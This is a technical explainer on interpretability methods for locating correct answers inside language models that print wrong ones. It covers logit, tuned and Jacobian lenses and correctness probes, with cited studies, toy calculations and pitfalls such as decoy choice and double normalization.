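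The paper's summary gives these figures as 30% for wrong outputs and 78% for right ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of these errors happen because the model never extracts the fact, and that in a smaller group the model extracts it but later layers suppress it. The Barrow question belongs to the first group because the probability of the correct answer stayed low at every layer.

Each percentage is an average of peak shares, one for each type of question. The peak share is taken at the layer where the token ranked first most often. The correct answer may lead at layer 22 in one prompt and at layer 26 in another, so the share of errors in which it led at one or more layers could be higher than 31%.

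Two other features of the study limit how far the figure applies to small models in general. First, the study included only facts that the model could state in at least one wording, which excludes anything it had never stored. Calderon and colleagues found that missing facts were the usual problem in the smallest model they tested, so the share should be lower among all the errors of a model like that. Second, the wrong outputs were of different kinds. In a hand-sorted sample of about 200, a little over half named a wrong entity, while the rest were irrelevant or expressed uncertainty. When a model is about to write "not clear", the word "mathematics" is unlikely to rank first at that position, even if the model could produce it a few words later.

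With the logit lens, correct outputs also became readable earlier, at around layer 20, while wrong ones generally appeared only in the last two layers. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on how the output token's probability changed from layer to layer. It detected wrong outputs with an 88% success rate, and this use of the lens doesn't require an answer key.

At first sight, Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, contradicts the finding that correct answers usually take the lead before the output. Gao defines an answer's emergence point as the first layer at which it enters the top k tokens:

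L_emerge = min { ℓ : rank of the answer in W_U · Norm(x(ℓ)) ≤ k }

Gao applied this, with k set to 10, to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The share of correct answers that never entered the top ten at an intermediate layer ranged from 26.8% in Mistral-7B to 93.4% in Pythia-6.9B. It was 85.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and a lens fitted to that model gave almost the same result. Gao calls this "late crystallization" and takes it to mean that factual knowledge becomes explicit abruptly at the final layer.

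The figures don't distinguish answers that enter the top ten only at the final layer from answers that never enter it, because Gao assigns both to the final layer. The measurement also includes every question, whether or not the model would have answered it correctly. Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer from a list on only 22% of the questions, which suggests that many of the answers assigned to the final layer never entered the top ten.

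A control experiment in the paper also supports this. Gao ran the same measurement on sentiment classification, where the answer is a simple label. Qwen2.5-7B, which can do the task, had a late rate of 0.5%. Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B, which could not do it without worked examples, had a late rate of 100%. Gao excludes those two from the comparison for that reason, but their results show that a model that cannot do the task gets the same score as one whose answer forms only in the final layers.

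TruthfulQA is also poorly suited to measuring first tokens. Many of its reference answers are whole sentences, so the first token may be "The" or "You", and the model can express the same answer with a different opening. When Gao tightened the criterion to the top-ranked token, the late rate in Qwen2.5-7B reached 100%, meaning that the correct first token never ranked first at any intermediate layer for any of the 817 questions. Jiang and colleagues used prompts that led straight to a short answer, and found the correct token ranked first in most of their successful runs. Differences in the questions and scoring probably explain much of the gap between the two studies.

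The late rate also depends on the model. In a pilot with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 85.9% to 37.3%. Gao's figures suggest that absence from the intermediate top ten is common and doesn't prove that a particular answer is missing.

An answer can also stay near the top of the ranking without ever reaching first place. In *Density Field State Space Models*, Shinde (2026) compressed Mamba-2, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, to 278 megabytes by reducing most of its weights to a single bit. Mamba-2 carries a fixed-size summary from one token to the next, instead of attending to earlier positions as a transformer does. It still has 48 layers and an unembedding, so the logit lens applies.

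For "The capital of France is", the rank of "Paris" worsened over roughly the first dozen layers, then improved rapidly up to layer 31. From layer 35 on, it stayed between second and fifth place. None of the capitals Shinde tested ever ranked first, and by the last layer the lens reading was a closing bracket and a full stop. The right answer ranked first only for the prompt "Two plus two equals".

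This differs from the Finland case because "Paris" never had the lead. A token ranked third may also still have a low probability. In a related experiment, Shinde swapped the internal state of one country's prompt into another's, and all 45 pairs of capitals switched order within the same narrow band of layers. The state clearly carried information about which country the prompt had named, yet the capitals had probabilities of only 0.1% to 1%. Shinde notes that the uncompressed model doesn't rank city names first either, so the compression is not the cause.

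### Errors to expect

In early layers, the top token often reflects little more than word frequency. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a lens fitted to each model to read the top-ranked token at each layer, and sorted these tokens by their frequency in English Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of those early predictions changed before the output. A top rank for "the" at layer 2 is therefore almost no evidence of why the model printed "the" at the end.

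The logit lens can also produce nonsense at a layer that holds usable information. At layer 3 of the compressed Mamba-2 model, it returned fragments such as "dust" and "undle", yet a simple classifier using the same vectors identified which of 19 categories a prompt belonged to with 94% accuracy. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some model families, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributes part of the difficulty to representational drift, meaning that layers may represent the same feature in different ways. Fitted lenses are meant to correct for this. The plain logit lens is safer to use on upper layers, but even there a researcher should first check that it gives sensible readings on prompts the model answers correctly.

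A researcher who checks many layers is likely to find a good reading by luck. Suppose a researcher compares the correct answer with four decoys and counts it as readable if it ranks first at any of ten layers. An answer with no real support has a 20% chance of ranking first at any given layer. If the layers were independent, it would have a 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, chance of ranking first at least once. Neighbouring layers give similar rankings, so the true chance is lower, though still above 20%. The researcher can correct for this by choosing the layer in advance on a separate set of questions, or by comparing the correct answer's best rank over the ten layers with each decoy's best rank, so that every candidate has the same number of chances.

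Without decoys, a high rank may reflect only the answer's type. Chughtai and colleagues added up the outputs of all the MLP blocks for the prompt "England has the capital city of" and listed the 51 tokens that the sum favoured most. Budapest and Oslo came first, Ottawa and Helsinki were in the top 21, and London was not on the list. If "Helsinki" had a similar rank for the Finland prompt, someone who didn't check other capitals could easily mistake a general boost to city names for knowledge of Finland.

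On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found that the valid option letters rise to the top ranks within about the first half of the network and that the model selects one of them later. In Pythia-6.9B, some middle layers favoured option A. If the correct answer is A, that bias will look like early knowledge of the answer.

Ambiguous first tokens are harder to interpret at an intermediate layer than at the output. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for philosophy students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in readings before the last layer, but the final layer's top token was "co", which looks meaningless on its own and was presumably the start of "copilot". The text that follows a printed token usually shows which word it began, but a token that led at layer 20 and was never printed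 has no continuation to inspect. The researcher therefore has to leave out beforehand any question in which a decoy shares its first token with the answer.

Reading a later token of the answer instead doesn't solve this. Gupta and colleagues, who analyzed only correct predictions, found that in answers of two or three tokens, the later tokens reached the top ranks at much earlier layers than the first. When the model predicts a later token, the prompt already contains the start of the answer, so the model has less left to recall.

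The last error comes from the software and can make a correct answer falsely appear to lose at the final layer. Some libraries return the last layer's vector after the final normalization and all the other layers' vectors before it. A program that applies the formula to every vector will then normalize the last one twice. Normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight as well as rescaling the vector to a standard size, so the second pass can change the result by applying those weights again.

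A toy model with two coordinates shows the effect. Let the vector be (1, 1), which already has the standard size (a root mean square of 1), and let the learned weights be 3 and 1. Normalizing once gives (3, 1). If the logit for "the" is the first coordinate and the logit for "Helsinki" is four times the second, "Helsinki" has the higher logit, 4 to 3, and the model prints it. Normalizing again shrinks (3, 1) to about (1.34, 0.45), and applying the weights gives (4.02, 0.45). Now "the" appears to have the higher logit, 4.0 to 1.8. The vectors from earlier layers are normalized only once, so their readings are unaffected, and the plot shows the top prediction changing from the correct answer to a filler word at the last step.

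*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* avoids normalizing a vector twice by skipping the step if the vector is already the output of a normalization layer. The normalization's learned weights can also be applied twice if a library merges them into the unembedding when it loads the model. The documentation for the Tuned Lens software includes a code comment warning users to turn that option off, because the lens applies the final normalization itself. The readings in *interpreting GPT* are taken after the rescaling but before the learned weights are applied, so they don't exactly match the formula.

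Checking that the lens exactly reproduces the model's output distribution at the last layer catches all of these mistakes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* does this for every prompt. Comparing only the top token is not enough, because a faulty calculation can get that token right and still distort the margins between tokens.

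## Lenses fitted to the model

The logit lens can miss an answer that a layer stores in a form the unembedding cannot decode. Fitted lenses add a translation step for each layer, estimated from the model itself. The tuned lens uses the translation that best predicts the model's final output, while the Jacobian lens uses one based on how small changes at that layer affect the last layer. When the model gets a prompt wrong, the two lenses can give quite different results.

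### Why the unembedding can misread a middle layer

A toy model with two coordinates and no normalization shows the problem. Suppose the unembedding takes the logit for "Helsinki" from the second coordinate, but a middle layer stores the answer in the first, as the vector (1, 0). A later MLP block adds twice the first coordinate to the second. The final vector is (1, 2), which gives "Helsinki" a logit of 2. The logit lens skips the MLP block, so at the middle layer it gives "Helsinki" a logit of 0.

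In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues describe two ways this can happen in real models. Later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, so the unembedding relies on a constant that the logit lens leaves out. The other cause is representational drift. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the residual stream's pattern of variation changed steadily with depth, and two coordinates with very large variance did not appear until layer 4.

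The resulting errors can be large. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's average output probabilities. The two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter OPT model, the lens often returned the input token. For "The capital of Finland is", that would be "is".

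### The tuned lens

The tuned lens applies an affine map (a matrix and a constant vector) before the usual readout:

logits(ℓ) = W_U · Norm(A_ℓ x(ℓ) + b_ℓ)

The matrix A changes the coordinates, and b stands in for what the later layers add on average. Training leaves the model itself fixed and adjusts A and b to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the lens's probabilities are from the model's final ones:

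KL = Σ_v p_final(v) · log[p_final(v) / p_lens(v)]

Belrose and colleagues trained each lens for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. They trained it to match the model's own output rather than correct answers, so learning facts that the model lacks would not improve the lens's training score. Across the models they tested, the trained lenses predicted the output much better than the logit lens did. A lens trained on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model made from it, so researchers may be able to reuse a base model's lens on its instruction-tuned version.

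The same target causes the tuned lens's main error, which is showing the output too early. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model from Anthropic. One question required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". Their own method, the Jacobian lens, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

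A tuned lens can mislead a researcher looking for dropped answers in two ways. It can rank "Helsinki" highly at a layer that holds only the clues later layers will use to work out the answer. It can also miss an answer that is present. When the model is going to print "the", the lens's target on that prompt is "the". If the vector at layer 15 already makes "the" predictable, a well-trained lens will show "the" there, even if the vector also holds "Helsinki".

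In early layers, the tuned lens may hardly depend on the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues found that its matrix left the vectors in those layers almost unchanged, and that nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b.

### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. In this case, each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final vector per small change in one coordinate of the vector at layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues average these slopes over many texts and positions:

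J_ℓ = E[ ∂x_t′(L) / ∂x_t(ℓ) ], for all positions t and all t′ ≥ t

Here x_t(ℓ) is the residual stream at position t after layer ℓ, and L is the last layer. The usual readout follows:

lens_ℓ(x) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_ℓ x))

In the toy model, J has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). It turns the middle-layer vector (1, 0) into (1, 2) and so recovers the logit of 2. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens.

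Gurnee and colleagues fitted the Jacobian lens by running 1,000 passages of 128 tokens through the model and computing the slopes by backpropagation. They compared it with the other two lenses on six sets of prompts that required the model to work out a specific concept that was neither in the prompt nor the next token. The Jacobian lens ranked that concept higher than the others did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions. It still beat the other two when fitted on only ten passages. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's own next token, and all three gave mostly noise in the first third of the network.

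The condition t′ ≥ t means that the average includes effects on later tokens as well as the next one. This could help when the model writes other tokens before the answer. If a model is about to write "the city of Helsinki", "Helsinki" may rank highly in the Jacobian lens at the position where the model prints "the". For the same reason, a high rank doesn't mean that the model was close to printing the answer at that position.

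### Why slopes and not a regression

Nanda, who reviewed the work at Anthropic's request, explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* why he expects a Jacobian to work better than a regression from one layer to the last. A regression learns what the final layer usually contains when an earlier vector represents basketball, including related ideas that the layers in between will compute. A Jacobian measures what the model becomes more likely to output if the vector represents basketball slightly more strongly. A change that small doesn't trigger the further computation, so the reading stays closer to what the earlier layer contains.

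Much of this protection depends on averaging over unrelated text. Let c be 1 when a prompt is a request for Finland's capital and 0 otherwise, and suppose a later layer looks up the answer by adding 4 · max(0, c − 0.5) to the logit for "Helsinki". In a collection of text where c is 1 at one position in 1,000, a regression fits a logit of 2 to c = 1, so a lens fitted this way shows "Helsinki" before the lookup. The slope is 4 where c = 1 and 0 everywhere else, so the average Jacobian is only 0.004 and a lens based on it shows almost nothing.

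If the researcher averaged only over questions about Finland's capital, the slope would be 4 and the Jacobian lens would perform the lookup too. Earlier work that Gurnee and colleagues cite deliberately averaged a Jacobian over a few examples of musicians and their instruments, and the result could map "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". A researcher studying factual errors should therefore fit the lens on general text, not on the test questions.

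Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and considers it better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He also notes that versions restricted to the current position only mildly outperformed the logit lens in the quantitative tests, so most of the measured gain came from including future tokens. The gain may therefore be small when the answer is the next token, although Gurnee and colleagues reported that even the restricted version looked better in earlier layers.

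The Jacobian lens also has directions only for single tokens. It showed "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot", and it recovered concepts less often when their names had more tokens. Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative that averages the model's vectors just before each of about 12,700 common words. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but it sometimes showed the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

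Association is another source of false positives. Given only the word "shark", the Jacobian lens on Sonnet 4.5 also listed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Similarly, the lens could list "Helsinki" for a prompt about Finland even if the model hasn't retrieved which city is the capital. Other capitals are not enough as decoys, since a city like Stockholm has no special link to Finland. The decoys should also include Finnish cities such as Tampere and Turku.

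### GPT-2 and the comma problem

An informal replication on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium found no benefit from the Jacobian lens. It used 60 held-out prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's top output token. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. The exception was the medium model's first layer, where the Jacobian lens had a median rank of 220 and the logit lens 221.

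The first fit used only 30 passages, but a refit on 150 gave the same result. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still did better everywhere. It was also better at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, a task that should suit the fitted lens because it was built to include future tokens.

Keeping only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries appeared to reverse the result, and the Jacobian lens did better at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, and the top five were filler such as commas and spaces. Commas are common in ordinary text, so a lens that always predicts them gets a respectable average rank without using any information from the prompt.

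A researcher studying wrong outputs could easily mistake this fault for a finding about the model. If the lens ranks a comma first at every layer and the model then outputs a comma, the researcher might conclude that the model never formed an answer. Running the lens on unrelated prompts would show whether it ranks the comma first there too.

Token frequency also affects lenses that work properly. GPT-2's final normalization adds a learned constant vector, which the unembedding turns into a fixed bonus for each token. In the GPT-2 replication, this bonus correlated with the logarithm of token frequency at 0.656. Subtracting it worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. Both lenses include the bonus, so it didn't explain why one beat the other, but it did account for much of their apparent accuracy at early layers.

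The bonus can also change the order of two cities. Suppose it is 2.5 for "Toronto" and 1.0 for "Ottawa", and the rest of the reading gives "Toronto" 2.0 and "Ottawa" 3.0. "Toronto" then leads by 4.5 to 4.0, even though the part that depends on the prompt is higher for "Ottawa". A researcher testing whether the vector carries evidence for Ottawa should subtract the bonus, but one predicting what the model would print should leave it in, because the model's real output includes it.

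The Qwen and Gemma models use a final normalization without this constant, but their other weights may still favour common words. Choosing decoys of similar frequency reduces the problem in any model, as does subtracting the reading taken on a prompt with the subject removed. Holtzman and colleagues' method makes the same correction at the output.

### Better results on Qwen

Other informal tests favour the Jacobian lens. *JLence*, a reproduction on a single Mac, used a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. It tracked the rank of "Paris" among all tokens. The table gives its results for the three models with fewer than 8 billion parameters:

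| Model | Rank in the Jacobian lens | Rank in the logit lens, middle layers | Logit lens finds "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2–4 by layers 7–13 | 173–7,962 | around layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–61 by layers 8–10 | 50,000–120,000 | around layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 89 by layers 7–8 | 5,000–192,000 | around layer 18 |

The difference is striking, but the prompt is a poor test of recall because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A model could link the two directly without identifying France or retrieving its capital. "France" ranked first at layer 6 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which fits the two-step account, but related places such as Rome and Venice also appeared in the middle layers. Nanda raises a related concern from his replication on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the directions for France and Paris seemed linearly related. If so, a vector that represents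 only France would also raise the score for "Paris". A landmark outside the capital, such as the Sagrada Família in Barcelona, would be a better test.

The web tutorial *The Jacobian lens* covers more prompts. It reports fitting a lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B on 100 Wikipedia passages, which took about 11 hours on a laptop. The tutorial uses the six kinds of test from Gurnee and colleagues, where a score of 1 means the target concept always ranks first at some layer. The Jacobian lens scored higher than the other lens on all six, with 0.530 against 0.262 on two-step questions. Both lenses scored below 0.06 on two of the six. The scores use the best rank over 23 layers, which makes a high rank by chance more likely for both lenses.

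In one of the tutorial's examples, the small model makes an error. The prompt asks in French for the season after summer and ends with "l'". The model gave 67% of the probability to "année" (year) and 2.3% to the correct "automne". In the Jacobian lens, the English word "autumn" reached rank 9 at layer 20. The French fragment "autom", with a leading space, never got near the top, so a researcher who tracked only that fragment would have missed the signal.

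This is still not enough to call "automne" a dropped answer. "Season" reached rank 2 and "summer" rank 12, so the lens clearly picked up the topic. Because the example gives no ranks for "winter" or "spring", we can't tell whether "autumn" ranked highly as the answer or just as the name of a season.

### Why the small-model results differ

Most of the GPT-2 and Qwen results measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The main GPT-2 test measured how well each lens recovered the model's own next token, the task at which Gurnee and colleagues found the Jacobian lens worst. When *JLence* measured how often each lens agreed with the model's next token, the logit lens also tied or won in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the Jacobian lens led at layer 19, 10.7% to 2.7%. The large gains on small Qwen models came from looking for a particular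 concept before the model expressed it.

The models differ too. Belrose and colleagues note that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, which leaves less for a fitted lens to correct. That may also explain the failure on future tokens, which the replication measured in GPT-2 small at layer 9, near the top of the network. This is a guess, because the replication didn't test GPT-2 on the concept tests or Qwen on the future-token test. Its largest model also had only 355 million parameters, so the effects of size and model family are hard to separate.

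None of these small-model tests measured how often a lens ranks the correct answer above its decoys when the model's output is wrong. A lens that is good at finding the intermediate step "Mars" when the answer is "red" could plausibly do this too, but a researcher would still have to check it on the model being studied.

### What a blank reading means

A fitted lens can also miss information that the model uses. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with line breaks at the right width, which requires tracking the line's length, but no number appeared in the Jacobian lens reading. When they asked the model for the length directly, numbers appeared in the reading at twenty positions.

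They also list one-step factual recall among the tasks that largely bypass the representations this lens reads. They tested a range of tasks after removing the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions at each position across a band of layers, sparing directions for tokens already among the model's ten most probable outputs. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed, but accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero under the heaviest version of this removal.

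However, scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell well below those of a smaller Claude model. The claim that recall bypasses these representations therefore holds better for recognizing an answer in a list than for producing one. Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap between choosing and producing answers in their behavioural tests.

Small models may not divide the work this way. In *JLence*, removing these directions from models of up to 9 billion parameters did not selectively damage reasoning, and removing random directions did as much harm or more. So we can't assume that recall in a 1-billion-parameter model works the same way as in Sonnet 4.5. The lens also covers only part of what a layer represents, so the model may still have retrieved "Helsinki" even if it doesn't appear in the lens output.

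### Choosing a lens

The logit lens is worth trying first, on prompts that the model answers correctly. If it ranks the right answers above their decoys at the layers of interest, it is good enough, and a fitted lens would add another possible source of error. It will probably pass this test in GPT-2's upper layers. In models where the logit lens gives nonsense at the layers of interest, the choice of lens depends on the research question.

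A researcher should use the tuned lens to find out how early the printed token became predictable, since it is trained for that. The Jacobian lens is better for finding out whether the correct answer was present before another token became the top prediction, provided that the researcher fits it on general text and it beats the logit lens on the model being studied. Ordinary correct outputs are a weak test, because a lens can pass by predicting the next token. Prompts where the model prints "the" and then names the right city are a harder test. The lens should rank that city above its decoys at the position where the model prints "the". As with the layers, the researcher should use these prompts to choose the lens before looking at any failures.

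## Scoring candidate answers from hidden states

A lens ranks single tokens, so at the first word it can't separate "Santa Fe" from "Santa Ana", but a probe can score whole answers. The researcher writes a candidate answer after the question, runs the model over both, and trains the probe, a small classifier, to tell from the hidden state whether the candidate is correct. In some models, the probe picks out correct answers that the model almost never produces. However, a high probe score may be due to the supplied answer or the training on labelled examples, neither of which can explain a high rank in a lens.

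### How to build a probe

Most probes for answer correctness are linear. If h(q, a) is the hidden state after the model has processed question q and answer a, the score is

score(q, a) = σ(w · h(q, a) + b)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that correct answers score close to 1 and wrong ones close to 0. The language model itself doesn't change.

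Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained their probes on 2,000 questions, 500 for each of four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. They kept only questions the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, and used that answer as the correct example. For the wrong example, they drew 200 more answers at a sampling temperature of 2, which makes improbable tokens more likely, and picked an incorrect one at random. They ran the model over each question and answer as if it had generated the answer. They trained one probe per layer and chose the layer that did best on separate development questions. Probe performance mostly levelled off from about layer 11 or 12 of 32.

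If a researcher labels whatever the model outputs, most of the correct examples come from questions the model can answer and most of the wrong ones from questions it can't. A probe can then succeed by detecting whether the model can answer the question, without telling one answer from another. Taking a correct and a wrong example from the same question avoids this problem. Inventing the wrong answers carries a different risk, since the model may assign them low probability and the probe may learn to detect probability instead of correctness. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test whether either problem would have arisen in their data. Their method also leaves a difference besides correctness, because every correct example is a greedy answer and every wrong one comes from high-temperature sampling.

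If the probe learns in training that A is married to B, it has an unfair advantage when a test question asks who B is married to. Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed overlaps between the people and things in the training and test sets. To check whether the training text alone could help, they also used classifiers that were given only the words or their starting vectors. These classifiers reached 95.6% to 99.9% accuracy on the training set but 49.1% to 50.9% on the test set, where guessing gives 50%.

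The probe on the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 64.0% accuracy on the same test. The hidden states therefore carry some information about whether an answer is correct, but the probe still misjudged more than a third of the answers when it scored them one at a time.

### Familiar subject, likely error or correct answer

Researchers use probes to predict whether the model is familiar with a subject, whether a given answer is wrong, or which of several answers is right. These predictions are easy to confuse, but only a probe that identifies the right answer gives evidence that the model had it.

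Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals of familiarity in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then looked for directions that were active at the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. The best directions worked for all four types of subject. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

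Ferrando and colleagues changed the chat model's behaviour by strengthening these directions. When they strengthened the "unknown" direction, the 2-billion-parameter model refused to answer a question about where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the "known" direction made it produce a made-up birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

However, familiarity with a subject isn't enough to identify the correct answer. A model that names Albuquerque as the capital of New Mexico is probably familiar with the state, and the "known" direction at the state's name would be equally active if the model then answered Santa Fe. A subject can also count as known when the model has never stored the fact in question, because getting two other attributes right is enough.

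Other probes predict that the answer will be wrong. In the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a direction that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers on the internal states of six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, read at the first output token. They report about 75% accuracy, but the improvement over always predicting the more common outcome varies by model. On the TriviaQA dataset, that baseline would be right 69.9% of the time for Llama 3 8B, and the best classifier on its hidden states reached 75.9%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 56.5% and 74.9%.

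Ferrando and colleagues read their error signal before the answer begins, so it has only one value per question. That value can indicate that an error is likely, but it can't be used to rank Santa Fe above Albuquerque.

A probe that reads the answer can have the same weakness without the researcher noticing. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the model answers them correctly in 90% of samples, while the other half are hard, and it answers them correctly in 10%. A probe that scores all answers to easy questions high and all answers to hard questions low has an AUC of 0.90. If we pair a random correct answer with a random wrong one, the correct answer comes from an easy question and the wrong one from a hard question 81% of the time, so the probe ranks them correctly. Another 18% of pairs are ties, which count half. But the probe can't help choose between answers to the same question,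 because it gives them all the same score.

### Reading the state at the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used probes both to detect errors and to choose between answers. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They did not limit the length of the answers, so they had to decide which token to probe. They use the term "exact answer tokens" for the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, such as those of "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". A program found these tokens by matching the accepted answer where it could, and otherwise a language model extracted the answer.

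The table gives the AUC of probes that predict whether an answer to a TriviaQA question is correct:

| Token read | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Reading at the answer gave the best result in both models. If a model prints "the city of Santa Fe", the researcher should read the state at "Fe", not at "the" or the final full stop. But the probe at the end of the question already reached an AUC of 0.76 or 0.77, before the model had written anything. That part of the signal can only be about the question, so an AUC of 0.85 doesn't mean the probe is good at telling two answers apart.

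Choosing between answers is a more direct test. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 responses per question at a temperature of 1 and kept the one with the highest probe score. They compared this with greedy decoding, a random sample and the most frequent answer. They also looked separately at questions on which the model was consistently wrong, meaning that it gave the same wrong answer in at least half of the samples but produced the correct one at least once. The table shows the percentage of TriviaQA questions answered correctly:

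| Model | All: greedy | All: most frequent | All: probe | Consistently wrong: greedy | Consistently wrong: random | Consistently wrong: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 65 | 62 | 3 | 20 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 63 | 67 | 71 | 11 | 15 | 53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66 | 68 | 68 | 6 | 18 | 35 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 69 | 71 | 73 | 12 | 22 | 43 |

In one example, Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral 7B Instruct which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once, but the probe picked Blaenavon.

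The rise from 11% to 53% on such questions is impressive, but greedy decoding is bound to do badly on them because they were chosen as ones the model usually gets wrong. A randomly sampled answer, which is right 15% of the time, is a fairer baseline. Even that may be too easy to beat when the model gives only two different answers, because a score based on the town's name and unrelated to correctness would still choose correctly between Blaenavon and Caerleon half the time.

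Better evidence comes from questions on which the model gave a correct and a wrong answer at similar rates, each at least five times. The probe picked a correct answer for 78% of these questions in Mistral 7B Instruct, compared with 45% for a randomly sampled answer and 50% for the most frequent answer. In the instruction-tuned Llama, it was right on 60%, compared with 42% and 46%. In base Mistral, it did hardly better than the most frequent answer (54% against 52%), and the table shows no overall gain for that model either. Hidden states can therefore help to select the correct answer, but how much depends heavily on the model.

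The probes also transferred poorly between datasets. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of their ten datasets and tested it on the others, most AUCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat a score based only on the model's output logits. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts from memory.

Even the raw transfer results are inflated, because Orgad and colleagues took the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC. A probe that ranked wrong answers above correct ones could still count as a success, and no result could fall below 0.5. A researcher can't assume that a probe trained on arithmetic or sentiment will detect errors about capitals.

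### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman and colleagues used their probes to ask whether models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs show. They measure knowledge by pairing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and counting how often a score puts the correct answer higher:

K(q) = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The full definition averages this over different phrasings of the question, although the experiments used only one. K depends on the scoring method, so researchers can compute it separately from the model's output probabilities and from its hidden states. If scoring with hidden states gives a significantly higher average K than every output-based method, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

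An invented question shows how this works. The researcher asks for the capital of New Mexico and scores two forms of the correct answer and four wrong answers, which makes eight pairs:

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque | no | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Santa Fe | yes | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Las Cruces | no | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Santa Fe, NM | yes | 0.02 | 0.30 |
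| Roswell | no | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Taos | no | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Output probability ranks "Santa Fe" above three of the four wrong answers and "Santa Fe, NM" above two, so K is 5/8, or 0.625. The probe score ranks "Santa Fe" above all four and "Santa Fe, NM" above three, so K is 7/8, or 0.875. The probe orders two more pairs correctly, a relative gap of (0.875 − 0.625) / 0.625, or 40%.

Only one of those two pairs concerns the model's mistake of ranking "Albuquerque" above "Santa Fe". If the probe had ranked "Albuquerque" first and both correct forms next, it would still have ordered six pairs correctly. The relative gap would then have been 20%, even though both the probe and the model ranked "Albuquerque" above "Santa Fe". Gekhman and colleagues therefore also report a stricter measure, K*, which is 1 if the score orders every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

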